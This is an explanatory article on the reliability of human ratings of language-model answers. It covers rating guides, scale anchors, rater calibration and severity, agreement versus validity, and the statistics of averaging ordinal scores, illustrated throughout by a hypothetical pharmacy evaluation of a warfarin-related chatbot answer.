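# How reliable are human ratings of language-model answers? Rating scales, checklists, rater training and agreement

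## How people rate the answers of language models

In human evaluation of language models, people judge the text the models produce. In the most familiar form, a rater reads an answer and scores it for one quality, such as accuracy, often on a scale from 1 to 5. The rater may be a physician, a student, a patient or a crowd worker hired online. The quality being judged is called a *dimension*, each choice on the scale is a *rating option*, and the written definition or example that explains an option is an *anchor*.

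People rate language-model answers because most questions that users ask have no single correct answer. A program can mark a multiple-choice exam or count the words that an answer shares with a reference text. But two answers can share most of their words and give opposite advice, as "take it with food" and "do not take it with food" do. The review *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) states that similarity to a reference does not reliably capture factual correctness, reasoning or usefulness, and that several quite different answers may be equally good.

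### What the ratings are for

Developers use ratings to choose between models. In *Development and evaluation of a lightweight large language model chatbot*, Elangovan, Ong and colleagues (2025) trained five small models to answer patients' questions about medicines. A pharmacist with more than ten years of practice scored the answers, and the team built its chatbot on the model with the highest median total score and the most top marks for both safety and accuracy. Because only one person rated the answers at that stage, the team could not check the scores against another rater's.

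Hospitals may use ratings to decide whether to deploy a system. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which seven clinicians score machine-written summaries of emergency department notes, and the hospital's management reviews the results before the software goes into general use.

Researchers also use human ratings as the standard for testing LLM judges, language models that score the answers of language models. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), nine models judged 3,800 sets of answers by the same medical criteria as a panel of physicians, whose labels served as the benchmark. Faults in the human ratings can make such tests less accurate, because a judge that catches an error the physicians overlooked gets a lower score.

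Developers also use ratings to train and evaluate models. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) lists fine-tuning, preference data for reinforcement learning, and the training of LLM judges among the uses of human labels. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for the company, which turns their feedback into criteria for measuring its models.

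### One small study from start to finish

Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants to know whether a chatbot can answer patients' questions about their medicines. A patient taking warfarin, which slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The chatbot advises against ibuprofen because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. It recommends paracetamol instead, adding that paracetamol does not interact with warfarin and that the patient can take it every day for as long as the knee hurts. The advice about ibuprofen is correct, and paracetamol is the safer painkiller. But taking paracetamol regularly over a longer period can strengthen the effect of warfarin, so the last part of the answer is wrong. Three clinicians (a family doctor, a hospital doctor and a pharmacist) will score the answer for accuracy from 1 to 5.

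The pharmacy must first choose its questions. In *Human Evaluation*, a lecture on judging computer-generated text, Reiter describes a random sample as the default but warns that it may contain only common, straightforward cases. He suggests sampling within categories or deliberately adding difficult cases. The pharmacy might therefore collect forty questions, including ten about drug interactions.

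Healthcare studies rate answers on many dimensions, which Tam and colleagues sort into 17 groups, including accuracy, comprehensiveness, clarity, empathy, bias and harm. The warfarin answer would probably score well on clarity and less well on accuracy, which is a reason to score the two separately. In this study, raters score only accuracy.

The pharmacy then writes a rating guide, the document that raters consult while they score. Its core could look like this:

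| Score | Anchor for accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement is correct. |
| 4 | The answer contains a slip that would not change what the patient does. |
| 3 | The main advice is correct, but another statement is wrong and could change what the patient does. |
| 2 | The main advice is wrong, though some other statements are correct. |
| 1 | The main advice is wrong, and so is nearly everything else. |

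The warfarin answer earns a 3 under this guide. Published guides can be less complete. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reprint one that OpenAI used for news summaries, which has a seven-point accuracy scale but anchors for only four of the points (1, 4, 5 and 7). It does include a useful rule that a summary with any statement that isn't in the source, however small, can score no higher than 5.

The best choice of raters depends on which quality of an answer they are judging. Clinicians can spot a dangerous omission that a lay reader would miss, while patients can better judge whether they find an answer helpful. For their final comparison of chatbots, Elangovan and colleagues used four physicians, three pharmacists and a nurse, whose experience ranged from under two years to over ten. Reiter warns against asking computer science students to evaluate medical text, and notes that remote crowd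 workers may click at random or paste in replies from ChatGPT.

Before the main scoring, raters do a calibration round in which they score the same few answers separately, compare their scores and discuss the differences. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which covers spoken conversations with AI systems, three raters scored five sessions alone, then went through their disagreements dimension by dimension with a moderator before starting the main batch of 209. They left the anchors unchanged and recorded what they had agreed in informal notes, so a new team using the same guide would start with a slightly different understanding. In *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark for office tasks, the researchers discarded the practice ratings, which kept scores from before the discussion out of the results.

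In the main round, each clinician works alone. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) kept their raters from conferring and blinded them, so the raters did not know whether a physician or a model had written an answer. The pharmacy should both blind its raters and keep them from conferring. If the hospital doctor sees the pharmacist's score first, the two scores may reflect little more than one opinion.

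Suppose the family doctor and the hospital doctor each give the warfarin answer a 5, and the pharmacist gives it a 3. The pharmacy checks agreement across all forty answers, either by counting how often the scores match or by using a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. It has to use the original scores, because agreement will look excellent once the clinicians have discussed their differences, whatever it was before.

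The next step is to resolve disagreements, and a written rule helps. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters discuss any dimension on which their scores differ by two points or more. They share their scores and written justifications, agree on a final score, which may be one that neither of them gave, and record the reason. They only keep track of one-point gaps, in case a pattern emerges. In *EvoCowork*, a third rater makes the final decision on each disagreement. In the pharmacy example, the first rule would require a discussion of the gap between 5 and 3. The pharmacist would point to the effect of regular paracetamol, and the three raters would probably settle on 3, whereas a majority vote would have produced a 5.

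The last step is to summarise the scores for each dimension and test whether differences between chatbots could be due to chance. If the raters agreed poorly, Tam and colleagues recommend revising the guide, retraining the raters and scoring again. Reiter advises settling the whole procedure before the experiment starts and trying it out in a small pilot. Many published studies omit some of these steps or do not describe them.

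### Three things called a "checklist"

The word "checklist" causes some confusion in this literature, because authors use it for three different documents.

A *rating guide* is the set of instructions that raters consult while scoring, including the options and the definition of each. Tam and colleagues call this an "evaluation checklist". The table of anchors above is the main part of a rating guide.

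A *yes/no checklist* sets out specific criteria for an answer, and the rater marks each one as met or not met. For the warfarin answer, it might include "advises against ibuprofen" and "warns about regular use of paracetamol". The rater would mark the first as met and the second as not met, instead of choosing a number from 1 to 5. In practice, checklists often add a middle option. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), raters checking an LLM judge could mark each criterion as met, not met or uncertain.

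Researchers use a *reporting sheet* to record how they ran a study so that readers can assess it. A well-known one accompanies the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011. The strength-testing study *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods* reproduces its items, which include the number of raters, their training and experience, and whether they rated independently. A completed sheet does not prove that the ratings are good. *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* (Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues, 2026) notes that reporting guidelines do not prescribe how to design or conduct a study. They can still help with planning, and *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* recommends the 15-item GRRAS sheet for that purpose.

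### Agreement, reliability and validity

*Agreement* is the degree to which raters give the same answer the same score. *Reliability* is the degree to which differences between scores reflect differences between the answers rather than chance or the choice of rater. *Validity* is the degree to which the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. Pittelkow and colleagues observe that researchers often use "agreement" and "reliability" interchangeably, although the concepts are distinct.

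Suppose the pharmacy had recruited a third doctor instead of the pharmacist, and none of the three knew that regular paracetamol can interact with warfarin. All three would give the answer a 5. The score would be wrong, but because the doctors agreed, the answer wouldn't go to adjudication. The same can happen across a whole study. If the doctors miss every drug interaction but consistently notice wrong doses, their scores will match and will separate some better answers from some worse ones, but they will be too high wherever an interaction matters. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that raters may also have a stable preference for longer answers even when length has nothing to do with correctness, which makes their ratings reliable but invalid.

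Raters can also agree well when the scale is faulty. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models rate social media comments with a questionnaire about hate speech. The models agreed well on the question about violence, but a statistical analysis showed that its rating options did not work as an ordered scale, because a higher option did not consistently require a more hateful comment.

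Now suppose that the original three clinicians score three other answers as follows:

| Rater | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Hospital doctor | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Pharmacist | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No two clinicians give the same answer the same score, so exact agreement is zero. But all three rank the answers in the same order, with the same differences in score between them. The pharmacy could therefore rely on any one of them if it only wants to know which answer is best. But if it accepts answers that score 4 or more, the family doctor would accept two, the hospital doctor one and the pharmacist none.

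This pattern also occurs in real data, though less cleanly. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored 148 submissions from an experiment on creative work in teams. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36, and a standard agreement coefficient was close to zero. But the correlations between their team scores were between 0.35 and 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. The raters ordered the work similarly, though far from identically, which the agreement coefficient alone would not have shown.

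### Severe and lenient raters

The pharmacist in the table is *severe* and the family doctor is *lenient*, meaning that one rates lower than the others and one rates higher, by a steady amount whatever the answer. Random error can go in either direction. A tired rater might give an answer a 3 in the afternoon that would have received a 4 in the morning, and the next error may be too high. Averaging many ratings reduces random error because the errors tend to cancel. It doesn't reduce severity if the ratings all come from the same person, so the pharmacist could score a thousand more answers and still be two points below the family doctor.

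This matters most when different people rate different models. Suppose two chatbots are equally accurate, but the family doctor scores one and the pharmacist scores the other. The first will appear two points better. The simplest remedy is for every rater to score every answer, as in *Too Late to Prune*, so that a steady difference between raters affects all the answers equally. Where that is too expensive, the raters' assignments need to overlap enough for a statistical model to estimate each rater's severity and adjust for it.

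Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried such an adjustment on the news summaries mentioned above, which 15 trained raters had scored. In the raw averages, a model called T5 scored higher than the other trained models. After the adjustment, which also allowed for raters who kept to the middle of the scale, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and the new order is not necessarily the true one. This kind of adjustment measures a rater's severity relative to the other raters, so a rater who is right to give a low score, like the pharmacist who gave the warfarin answer its lowest score, can look too severe.

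### Scoring or comparing

In pairwise comparison, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. This removes some of the effect of rater severity, since a harsh rater is harsh on both answers. Singhal and colleagues used both pairwise comparison and single-answer scoring. When physicians scored answers to 140 questions one at a time, the results did not clearly separate the model Med-PaLM 2 from physicians. In pairwise comparisons on 1,066 questions, raters preferred the model's answers to physicians' answers on eight of nine dimensions. The larger sample may account for part of that difference. Singhal and colleagues expected comparison to reduce variation between raters, but did not measure whether it had. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) did measure this for aesthetic judgements, and found that individual raters' rankings were closer to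 the group's when they compared pairs than when they scored from 1 to 5. The drawback of pairwise comparison is that it doesn't show whether either answer is good. If one chatbot tells the warfarin patient to take ibuprofen with food and another says to take it before bed, a rater can choose between them even though the patient should follow neither.

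## What a rating option means

A score can show whether an answer is good enough only if raters mean roughly the same thing by each number. Kroll and Kraus (2024), in *Optimizing the role of human evaluation in LLM-based spoken document summarization systems*, argue that researchers should expect each rater to start with a different idea of what a 4 means, particularly if nobody has calibrated the scale.

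To prevent this, Tam and colleagues recommend that a rating guide at least list the options and define each one. Their example of such a list is a 1-to-5 accuracy scale on which 1 means inaccurate and 5 means accurate. The definitions of 2, 3 and 4 are harder to write, and they matter more for an answer that is mostly right but contains one serious mistake.

### Items and scales

Researchers often call any row of numbered options a Likert scale, after the psychologist Rensis Likert. Strictly, a single question with ordered options is a *Likert item*, and a *Likert scale* adds up the scores from several items about the same quality. The pharmacy's accuracy question is one item. If the pharmacy asked patients to score five statements about their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5, the total would be a Likert scale from 5 to 25.

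When several items are added into one score, a badly worded item affects only part of the result. If accuracy is rated with a single item, a rater who misunderstands it may get every accuracy score wrong. But adding scores makes sense only if the items measure the same quality. An answer that could put a patient in hospital might get 1 for accuracy, 5 for clarity and 5 for empathy, which adds up to a respectable 11 out of 15.

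### Labels for every option

Tam and colleagues reprint the question "Is the information presented balanced and unbiased?" from an earlier study. Raters answer on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 means no, 3 means partially and 5 means yes, but 2 and 4 are undefined. One rater could give a 4 to an answer with a single slanted sentence, while another could give a 4 to an answer that seems fine but that she hasn't checked.

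Even the 3 ("partially") is unclear, because the question covers two qualities, balance and lack of bias. The warfarin answer rejects one painkiller and recommends another. One rater might consider that unbalanced but unbiased, since the evidence favours paracetamol, and choose 3 because the answer meets one of the two conditions. Another might take "balanced" to mean fair to the evidence and choose 5.

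A second item in the same collection defines all of its options. It measures how much a chatbot's answers differ when someone asks the same question more than once:

| Score | Label | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrelevant | The answers differ only in wording, style or layout. |
| 2 | Minor | The content differs, but not in the main points the patient needs. |
| 3 | Major | Some differences affect the main points. |
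| 4 | Incompatible | The answers are incompatible with each other. |

Suppose the pharmacy asks the warfarin question twice and the first answer recommends paracetamol. The pair scores 2 if the second answer makes the same recommendation and also suggests an ice pack, 3 if it adds a warning about regular use of paracetamol, and 4 if it recommends ibuprofen. Raters may still disagree about what counts as a main point, but they know they have to decide that. The item measures only consistency, so a chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice twice gets the best score.

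Other items define only the ends. On a satisfaction scale that Tam and colleagues list, 1 means "dissatisfied with the experience" and 10 means "very satisfied". These ends don't match, because a 1 covers both mildly disappointed and furious users. Kroll and Kraus used a fluency item that defines a 5 as clear, professional prose without grammatical errors. For all lower scores, it lists possible faults, such as misspellings and ambiguous phrases. Raters therefore know which faults lower the score but not by how much. Kroll and Kraus partly made up for this by showing raters one excellent and one poor summary before they started.

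### Agreeing with a statement

Many questionnaires have raters mark how much they agree with a statement. For example, Tam and colleagues list the statement "The differential diagnoses were all plausible", which refers to the conditions that might explain a patient's symptoms. A doctor who disagrees may have found one implausible diagnosis or ten. Researchers can instead ask about the quality directly, for example how many of the diagnoses were plausible, with the options "all", "most", "about half", "few" and "none". Survey researchers call these *item-specific* options.

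*Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (Saris, Revilla and colleagues, 2010) gives four reasons why someone might disagree with the statement "I am generally a happy person". The person may be unhappy, neither happy nor unhappy, happy only slightly more than half the time, or happy all the time and find "generally" too weak. "Strongly" is ambiguous too, because some people use it to show how far they are from the statement and others to show how sure they are.

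Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples of the public. Respondents answered questions on the same topics twice, about an hour apart, and randomly chosen groups received different formats. From the correlations between answers, the researchers estimated each question's *quality*: the share of the variation in answers that reflects people's opinions on the topic rather than random error or their habits in using the format. One experiment asked about the effects of immigration. The average quality across 23 countries was as follows:

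| Format | Effect on the economy | Effect on cultural life | Effect on the country as a place to live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-specific, 11 options | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Agree/disagree, 5 options | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Agree/disagree, 7 options | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Agree/disagree, 11 options | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The item-specific questions came earlier in the interview, which may have raised their quality. In a related experiment, one group answered the same item-specific questions in both parts, and quality fell from 0.85–0.89 in the earlier part to about 0.76 in the later one. Five-option agree/disagree questions in the later part scored about 0.5, so the order explains some of the gap but not most of it.

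There were exceptions. In Belgium, people gave better-quality answers to questions about work when they rated how true a statement was. In all 14 countries of another experiment, people gave poor-quality answers to an item-specific question about how often doctors keep the whole truth from patients. Saris and colleagues think that respondents didn't know the answer. A rater who doesn't know whether a medical claim is true would have the same problem, however good the options are.

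A common explanation for the weakness of agree/disagree questions is *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Someone who acquiesces may agree both that they rarely feel sad and that they often do. According to Saris and colleagues, more than a hundred studies have found this tendency. Some researchers attribute it to politeness. Others attribute it to deference, since respondents assume that the researcher believes the statement. A third explanation is that people who want to save effort look only for reasons why a statement might be true. A clinician who rates her own hospital's chatbot might be similarly inclined to agree with "The answer is accurate", although Saris and colleagues studied the general public, not expert raters.

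Researchers often try to cancel out acquiescence by mixing positive and negative statements, but reversing a statement can lower its quality. When Saris and colleagues asked about doctors' behaviour, two statements containing "usually" had a quality of about 0.4, and the same statements with "rarely" had about 0.2. Mixing also puts people who agree with everything in the middle of the combined scale, although there is no evidence that they belong there.

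Other research provides weaker evidence against agree/disagree questions. A 2022 review in *Research in Social and Administrative Pharmacy* found three studies in which item-specific questions had higher validity, six with no consistent difference, and none in which agree/disagree questions did better. Reliability was higher for item-specific questions in five studies, higher for agree/disagree questions in two, and no different in another two. *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) also argues that there is little evidence that rewriting the options improves the data.

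Acquiescence may also not be the main problem with agree/disagree questions. The SOM Institute (2023), a Swedish survey organisation, found that they produced lower-quality data but thought acquiescence was an unlikely cause. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports that the size of the bias varies between groups of respondents and between topics. For rating chatbot answers, the ambiguity of "disagree" is reason enough to prefer item-specific options. Their main drawback is that each question needs its own set, but writing these takes little time in a study with only a few dimensions.

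### How many options

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Preston and Colman asked 149 people to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited, using scales with 2 to 11 options and one with 101. The scales with two, three or four options did relatively poorly on several measures of reliability, validity and how well they distinguished respondents' views. Results improved as the number of options increased, up to about seven.

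More options don't always help, though. When Saris and colleagues asked people how varied, secure and safe their work was, item-specific questions with four labelled options had a quality of about 0.8. Questions with eleven options and labels only at the ends did about as well. With agree/disagree questions, going from five options to seven or eleven lowered the quality, as the table above shows. A practical limit on the number of options in a rating guide is how many levels its writers can define. If they can't describe how an answer that deserves a 6 differs from one that deserves a 7, raters will have to decide for themselves.

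In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students each scored the same 150 items on three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100), giving 5,400 scores in total. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, covering toxic language, moral choices, summaries, truthfulness, sentence similarity and open-ended questions. Sessions with different scales were about a week apart, and the items appeared in a new random order each time, so that raters would be less likely to repeat a score from memory.

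The raters agreed well with one another on every scale. Li and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when differences in scores come entirely from differences between the items. It was 0.957 on the 0–5 scale, 0.941 on 0–10 and 0.953 on 0–100. These figures are for the average of all twelve raters, and many studies have only two or three. The paper's formulas imply that a single rater's scores would have an ICC of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63 on the same three scales. Raters were most reliable with the 0–100 scale on summaries and with the 0–5 scale on truthfulness.

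All of these figures compare different people who used the same scale, so they don't show whether someone who gave an item 4 out of 5 gave it about 80 out of 100 a week later. Li and colleagues collected the scores needed to check this, but they report consistency across scales only for six language models, which may be more or less consistent than people. The models' average ICC across the three scales was 0.96 for moral choices but only 0.74 for open-ended questions, so their scores on one scale didn't always correspond closely to their scores on another.

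The experiment also can't show how many options are best, because raters could use fractions on every scale and give 3.7 out of 5 as easily as 74 out of 100. The scales also had few anchors. For truthfulness, raters had to consider accuracy, completeness, common misconceptions and overall truthfulness, then give a single number with no definition of what any number meant. All the raters were graduate students and each benchmark had only 25 items, so small differences between the scales may not hold for other raters or items.

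### The middle option

One truthfulness item in that experiment was the question of who wrote the line "You cannot find peace by avoiding life". The answer given was Michael Cunningham, in his novel *The Hours*. Such an answer can hardly be half true, yet the raters' average was 3.07 out of 5. The instructions allowed raters to use intermediate values for uncertainty as well as for fine distinctions. A 3 could therefore mean "partly true" or "I don't know", and an average of 3 could also come from some raters being sure the answer was right and others being sure it was wrong.

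A "neutral" option causes the same trouble. In *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024), five medical experts rated answers to patients' questions about laboratory results. The options for correctness were "very high", "high", "neutral", "low" and "very low". An expert might choose "neutral" for an answer with as many errors as correct statements, or for one she couldn't assess.

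A study can solve this by defining the middle option as a particular level of quality and adding a separate "cannot judge" option that has no number. Removing the middle option doesn't solve the problem, because it forces unsure raters to guess. If raters often choose "cannot judge", the study probably needs raters with different expertise.

### Two questions in one item

A rating item that contains "and" often combines qualities that an answer can have separately. Tam and colleagues list an item on whether a model's reasoning is "clear, straightforward, and understandable". An explanation can be straightforward for a doctor and still use words that a patient doesn't understand. Another item is about whether models show awareness of their limitations while avoiding speculation and incorrect answers. A chatbot that says it lacks information but then speculates meets only the first part.

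The same problem can arise when the definition of a single item covers several qualities. Kroll and Kraus asked raters to score "organization" from 1 to 5, and defined it to include repetition, contradictions, length, chronological order and coherent themes. If a summary is short and chronological but contradicts itself, one rater may give it a 4 because it has only one fault, and another a 2 because the fault is serious. Splitting the item would separate these judgements. A team that needs one overall score can instead write a rule for mixed cases. For example, OpenAI's guide for news summaries capped the score of any summary with an unsupported statement.

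### Which end is good

In the laboratory-results study, 1 meant "very high" and 5 meant "very low", so a lower number was better for relevance, correctness and helpfulness. Raters who are used to 5 being the top mark can easily reverse the scale by mistake. If one of five raters gives a 5 where she meant a 1, the average rises by 0.8 points, which could be enough to change which of two chatbots ranks higher.

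The fourth quality is more confusing, because He and colleagues call it "safety" in most of the paper and "potential harm" in their table of agreement between raters. A 1 would be the best possible score for safety but the worst for potential harm. They write in the caption to their results that lower scores are better, which fits "safety", but readers can't tell from these labels which term the experts saw.

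The direction can even change within a study. On the item about balanced and unbiased information, the best answers get the highest number. Tam and colleagues list another item from the same study, on which 0 means that an answer contains no potentially harmful information and 1 means that it does. Adding the two scores would reward harmful answers. The simplest way to avoid this mistake is to show raters only the words and have the survey software assign the numbers, with higher numbers always meaning better answers.

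### Crowding at the top and avoiding the ends

The experts in the laboratory-results study gave GPT-4 one of the two best scores for accuracy in 32 of 35 ratings. The answers may well have deserved those scores, but lenient raters can produce the same pattern, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right. When nearly all scores are at the top, a better model also has almost no room to score higher, which researchers call a *ceiling effect*. Harder questions and clearer distinctions among good answers both help. "High" and "very high" leave the difference to the rater, while the pharmacy's guide separates an answer with no errors from one with a harmless slip.

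Other raters avoid both ends of the scale, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish allowed for this habit when they adjusted the scores of news summaries. An option with extreme wording can encourage it. Tam and colleagues list an option called "Absolutely reliable", which requires that scientific sources support all the information and that nothing is inaccurate, incomplete or missing. A careful doctor could hardly confirm that for any answer, so she would choose the next option down even for the best one. Kroll and Kraus showed their raters examples of excellent and poor summaries, which should reduce this problem.

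### Rewriting the accuracy item

The pharmacy's rating guide has an anchor for every option, but it doesn't cover omissions. Suppose a second chatbot tells the warfarin patient to avoid ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding, and adds that paracetamol is the safer painkiller. Both statements are correct, but the answer leaves out the warning about regular use of paracetamol. The family doctor gives it a 5, because the guide defines a 5 as an answer in which every statement is correct. The pharmacist gives it a 3, because the missing warning could change what the patient does.

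The pharmacy therefore rewrites the item. The question is now "How accurate are the statements in this answer?", and the options are:

| Score | Anchor for accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every statement is correct. |
| 4 | At least one statement is wrong, but no error could change what the patient does. |
| 3 | The main advice is correct, but at least one other statement is wrong and could change what the patient does. |
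| 2 | The main advice is wrong, but the answer also contains correct information that the patient could use. |
| 1 | The main advice is wrong, and the answer contains no other correct information that the patient could use. |
| No score | The rater cannot judge, even after looking up the facts. |

A note under the table defines the main advice as the reply to the patient's question, here whether ibuprofen is safe. It also tells raters to ignore omissions unless they make a statement false. For example, omitting the warning leaves "Paracetamol is the safer painkiller" true but makes "You can take paracetamol every day for as long as your knee hurts" false.

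Under the new guide, the second chatbot's answer gets a 5 for accuracy. That would be misleading if accuracy were the only score, so the pharmacy adds an item for completeness, "Does the answer leave out anything the patient needs?":

| Score | Anchor for completeness |
|---|---|
| 4 | It leaves out nothing that the patient needs. |
| 3 | It leaves out something useful, but this could not change what the patient does. |
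| 2 | It answers the question but leaves out something that could change what the patient does. |
| 1 | It does not answer the patient's question. |

The second chatbot's answer gets a 2 for completeness. The first chatbot's answer wrongly says that paracetamol doesn't interact with warfarin, and it also lacks the warning. Raters could take off points under both accuracy and completeness for this one mistake, so the pharmacy decides that a false statement about a subject counts only under accuracy. If nothing else is missing, the first answer then scores 3 for accuracy and 4 for completeness, and the second scores 5 and 2. Under the old guide, the pharmacist would have given both answers a 3, and the developers couldn't have told from the scores that one chatbot had made a false claim and the other had left out a warning.

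## What is lost when ordinal ratings are averaged

The pharmacy's accuracy options are ranked, so a 5 is better than a 4, but the numbers don't show by how much. Going from 4 to 5 removes a harmless slip, while going from 2 to 3 changes the main advice from wrong to correct. Statisticians call such scores *ordinal data*. In *interval data*, such as temperatures in degrees Celsius, equal differences between the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured.

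Averaging treats ordinal scores as interval data. If one answer drops from 5 to 4 and another rises from 1 to 2, the mean stays the same, as though the two changes were equally important.

### An example in which the order reverses

Suppose raters score four answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 to 5, and answers with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are worth 0, 6, 8, 9 and 10 to the user. An answer that scores 1 is worth nothing because it is dangerous.

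| Model | Scores | Mean score | Value of each answer | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4.0 | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 7.5 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 3 | 3.75 | 9, 9, 9, 8 | 8.75 |

A has the higher mean score, but B is worth more to the user. Compared with B, A has three ratings of 5 instead of 4 and one rating of 1 instead of 3. If all steps on the scale are equal, A gains 3 and loses 2, but with the user's values it gains 3 and loses 8.

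The median doesn't solve the problem, since it is 5 for A and 4 for B. Rank tests, which use only the order of the scores, also favour A, because A's score is higher in 12 of the 16 possible pairs. The essay *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) argues that anyone who ranks two sets of ratings, even by formula, has taken a position on how much a few very bad results matter.

Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for *stochastic dominance* before comparing means. One model dominates another if its share of answers at or above each option is at least as large as the other's, and larger for at least one option. The dominant model then has the higher mean whatever values are assigned to the options, as long as higher options get higher values. Neither model dominates here, because 75% of A's answers score 5 and none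 of B's do, but all of B's answers score at least 2 and only 75% of A's do.

### What a mean score assumes

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, set out what has to be true for mean ratings to show which model people prefer. Their argument has five premises:

1. A rating estimates how good the rater finds an answer, which economists call its *utility*.
2. A model is like a lottery over the answers it might produce, so the mean rating estimates the lottery's expected utility.
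3. Expected utility matches a rater's preferences only if those preferences follow certain rules. For example, a rater who prefers X to Y must still prefer X after the same share of a third model's answers is mixed into both.
4. The rating options must be equal steps in utility.
5. Raters must agree on the best and worst possible answers and assign each the same utility. Otherwise one rater's 4 may not be comparable with another's.

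Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that three assumptions behind averaging ratings often fail. The first is that a rater who prefers model X to model Y will still prefer it when each is mixed with a third model. If the third model sometimes produces offensive text, both mixtures may be unusable, and the rater stops caring which is better. The second is that raters perceive the steps on the scale as equal, which nobody can verify. The third is that raters agree on the best answer, but open-ended tasks such as storytelling have no single best answer.

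Researchers seldom justify treating ratings as interval data. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky report that 31 of 38 papers treated Likert ratings this way, and only one of the 31 justified it. They cite *The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019), which gives the total as 37, not 38. That review also found that 37 of 48 papers using other rating scales treated the scores as interval data, and two of the 37 justified it.

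Even when the steps on a rating scale are equal, averaging can put models in the wrong order, because raters have to round. Suppose a rater places utilities between 0 and 5 and rounds each one up to a whole number. Model X gives two answers with a utility of 4.0, and both score 4. Model Y gives answers with utilities of 4.1 and 3.1, which score 5 and 4. Y has the higher mean score (4.5 against 4.0) but the lower mean utility (3.6 against 4.0). The order reverses when rounding adds more to the worse model's mean than to the better model's, by an amount larger than the true gap. Here rounding adds 0.9 to Y's mean and nothing to X's, while the true gap is 0.4. Rounding up adds less than one point, so it can reverse the order only when the models' mean utilities are less than a point apart.

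Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also ran an experiment in which 90 crowd workers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, an early language model. The workers rated each story from 1 to 5 and also estimated the chance that one writer was better than another. The researchers expected larger models to beat smaller ones, and people to beat the smallest model and tie with the largest. The direct estimates matched all five expectations, but the mean ratings matched only two. In two of the other three cases, the larger model had the higher mean rating, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mean ratings can miss differences than that they can reverse them, and it can't show whether unequal steps on the rating scale were the cause.

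Proposed remedies include continuous scales and examples of the best and worst possible answers. A slider from 0 to 100 removes most of the rounding, but a rater may still treat the gap from 0 to 10 as larger than the one from 90 to 100.

### False positives, misses and reversals

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated it as interval data. They showed that treating ordinal data as interval data can lead researchers to find differences that don't exist, miss real ones, or get the direction of a difference wrong.

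A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows how all three can arise when groups differ in spread as well as in average. To see why, suppose each answer has a hidden quality on a continuous scale. Raters give a 1 below −1.5, a 2 up to −0.5, a 3 up to 0.5, a 4 up to 1.5 and a 5 above that. If each chatbot's hidden quality follows a normal distribution, the mean scores are:

| Chatbot | Mean hidden quality | Standard deviation | Mean score |
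|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.48 |
| D | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.97 |
| E | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.23 |
| F | 2.6 | 2.0 | 4.48 |

Chatbots C and D have the same mean quality but very different average ratings, so comparing those ratings gives a false positive. C and F differ greatly in quality but have the same average rating, which is a miss. E is better than C on average but has a lower average rating, which is a reversal. These errors come from a ceiling effect. A chatbot whose answers vary in quality loses points for its bad answers but gains little for its best ones, because the rating scale has a maximum.

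But mean hidden quality may not be what matters. About 4% of E's answers would score 1, and almost none of C's would, so a hospital could reasonably choose C, even though Liddell and Kruschke would count C's higher score as an error.

### The defence of the mean

Many statisticians and researchers think these warnings are exaggerated. The dispute is mostly about *parametric tests*, such as the t-test and analysis of variance, which compare means and usually assume that errors are normally distributed. *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* summarises a 2010 review by Geoff Norman, a medical education researcher. Norman used real and simulated data to argue that parametric tests work with ordinal scores and are generally more robust than the alternatives.

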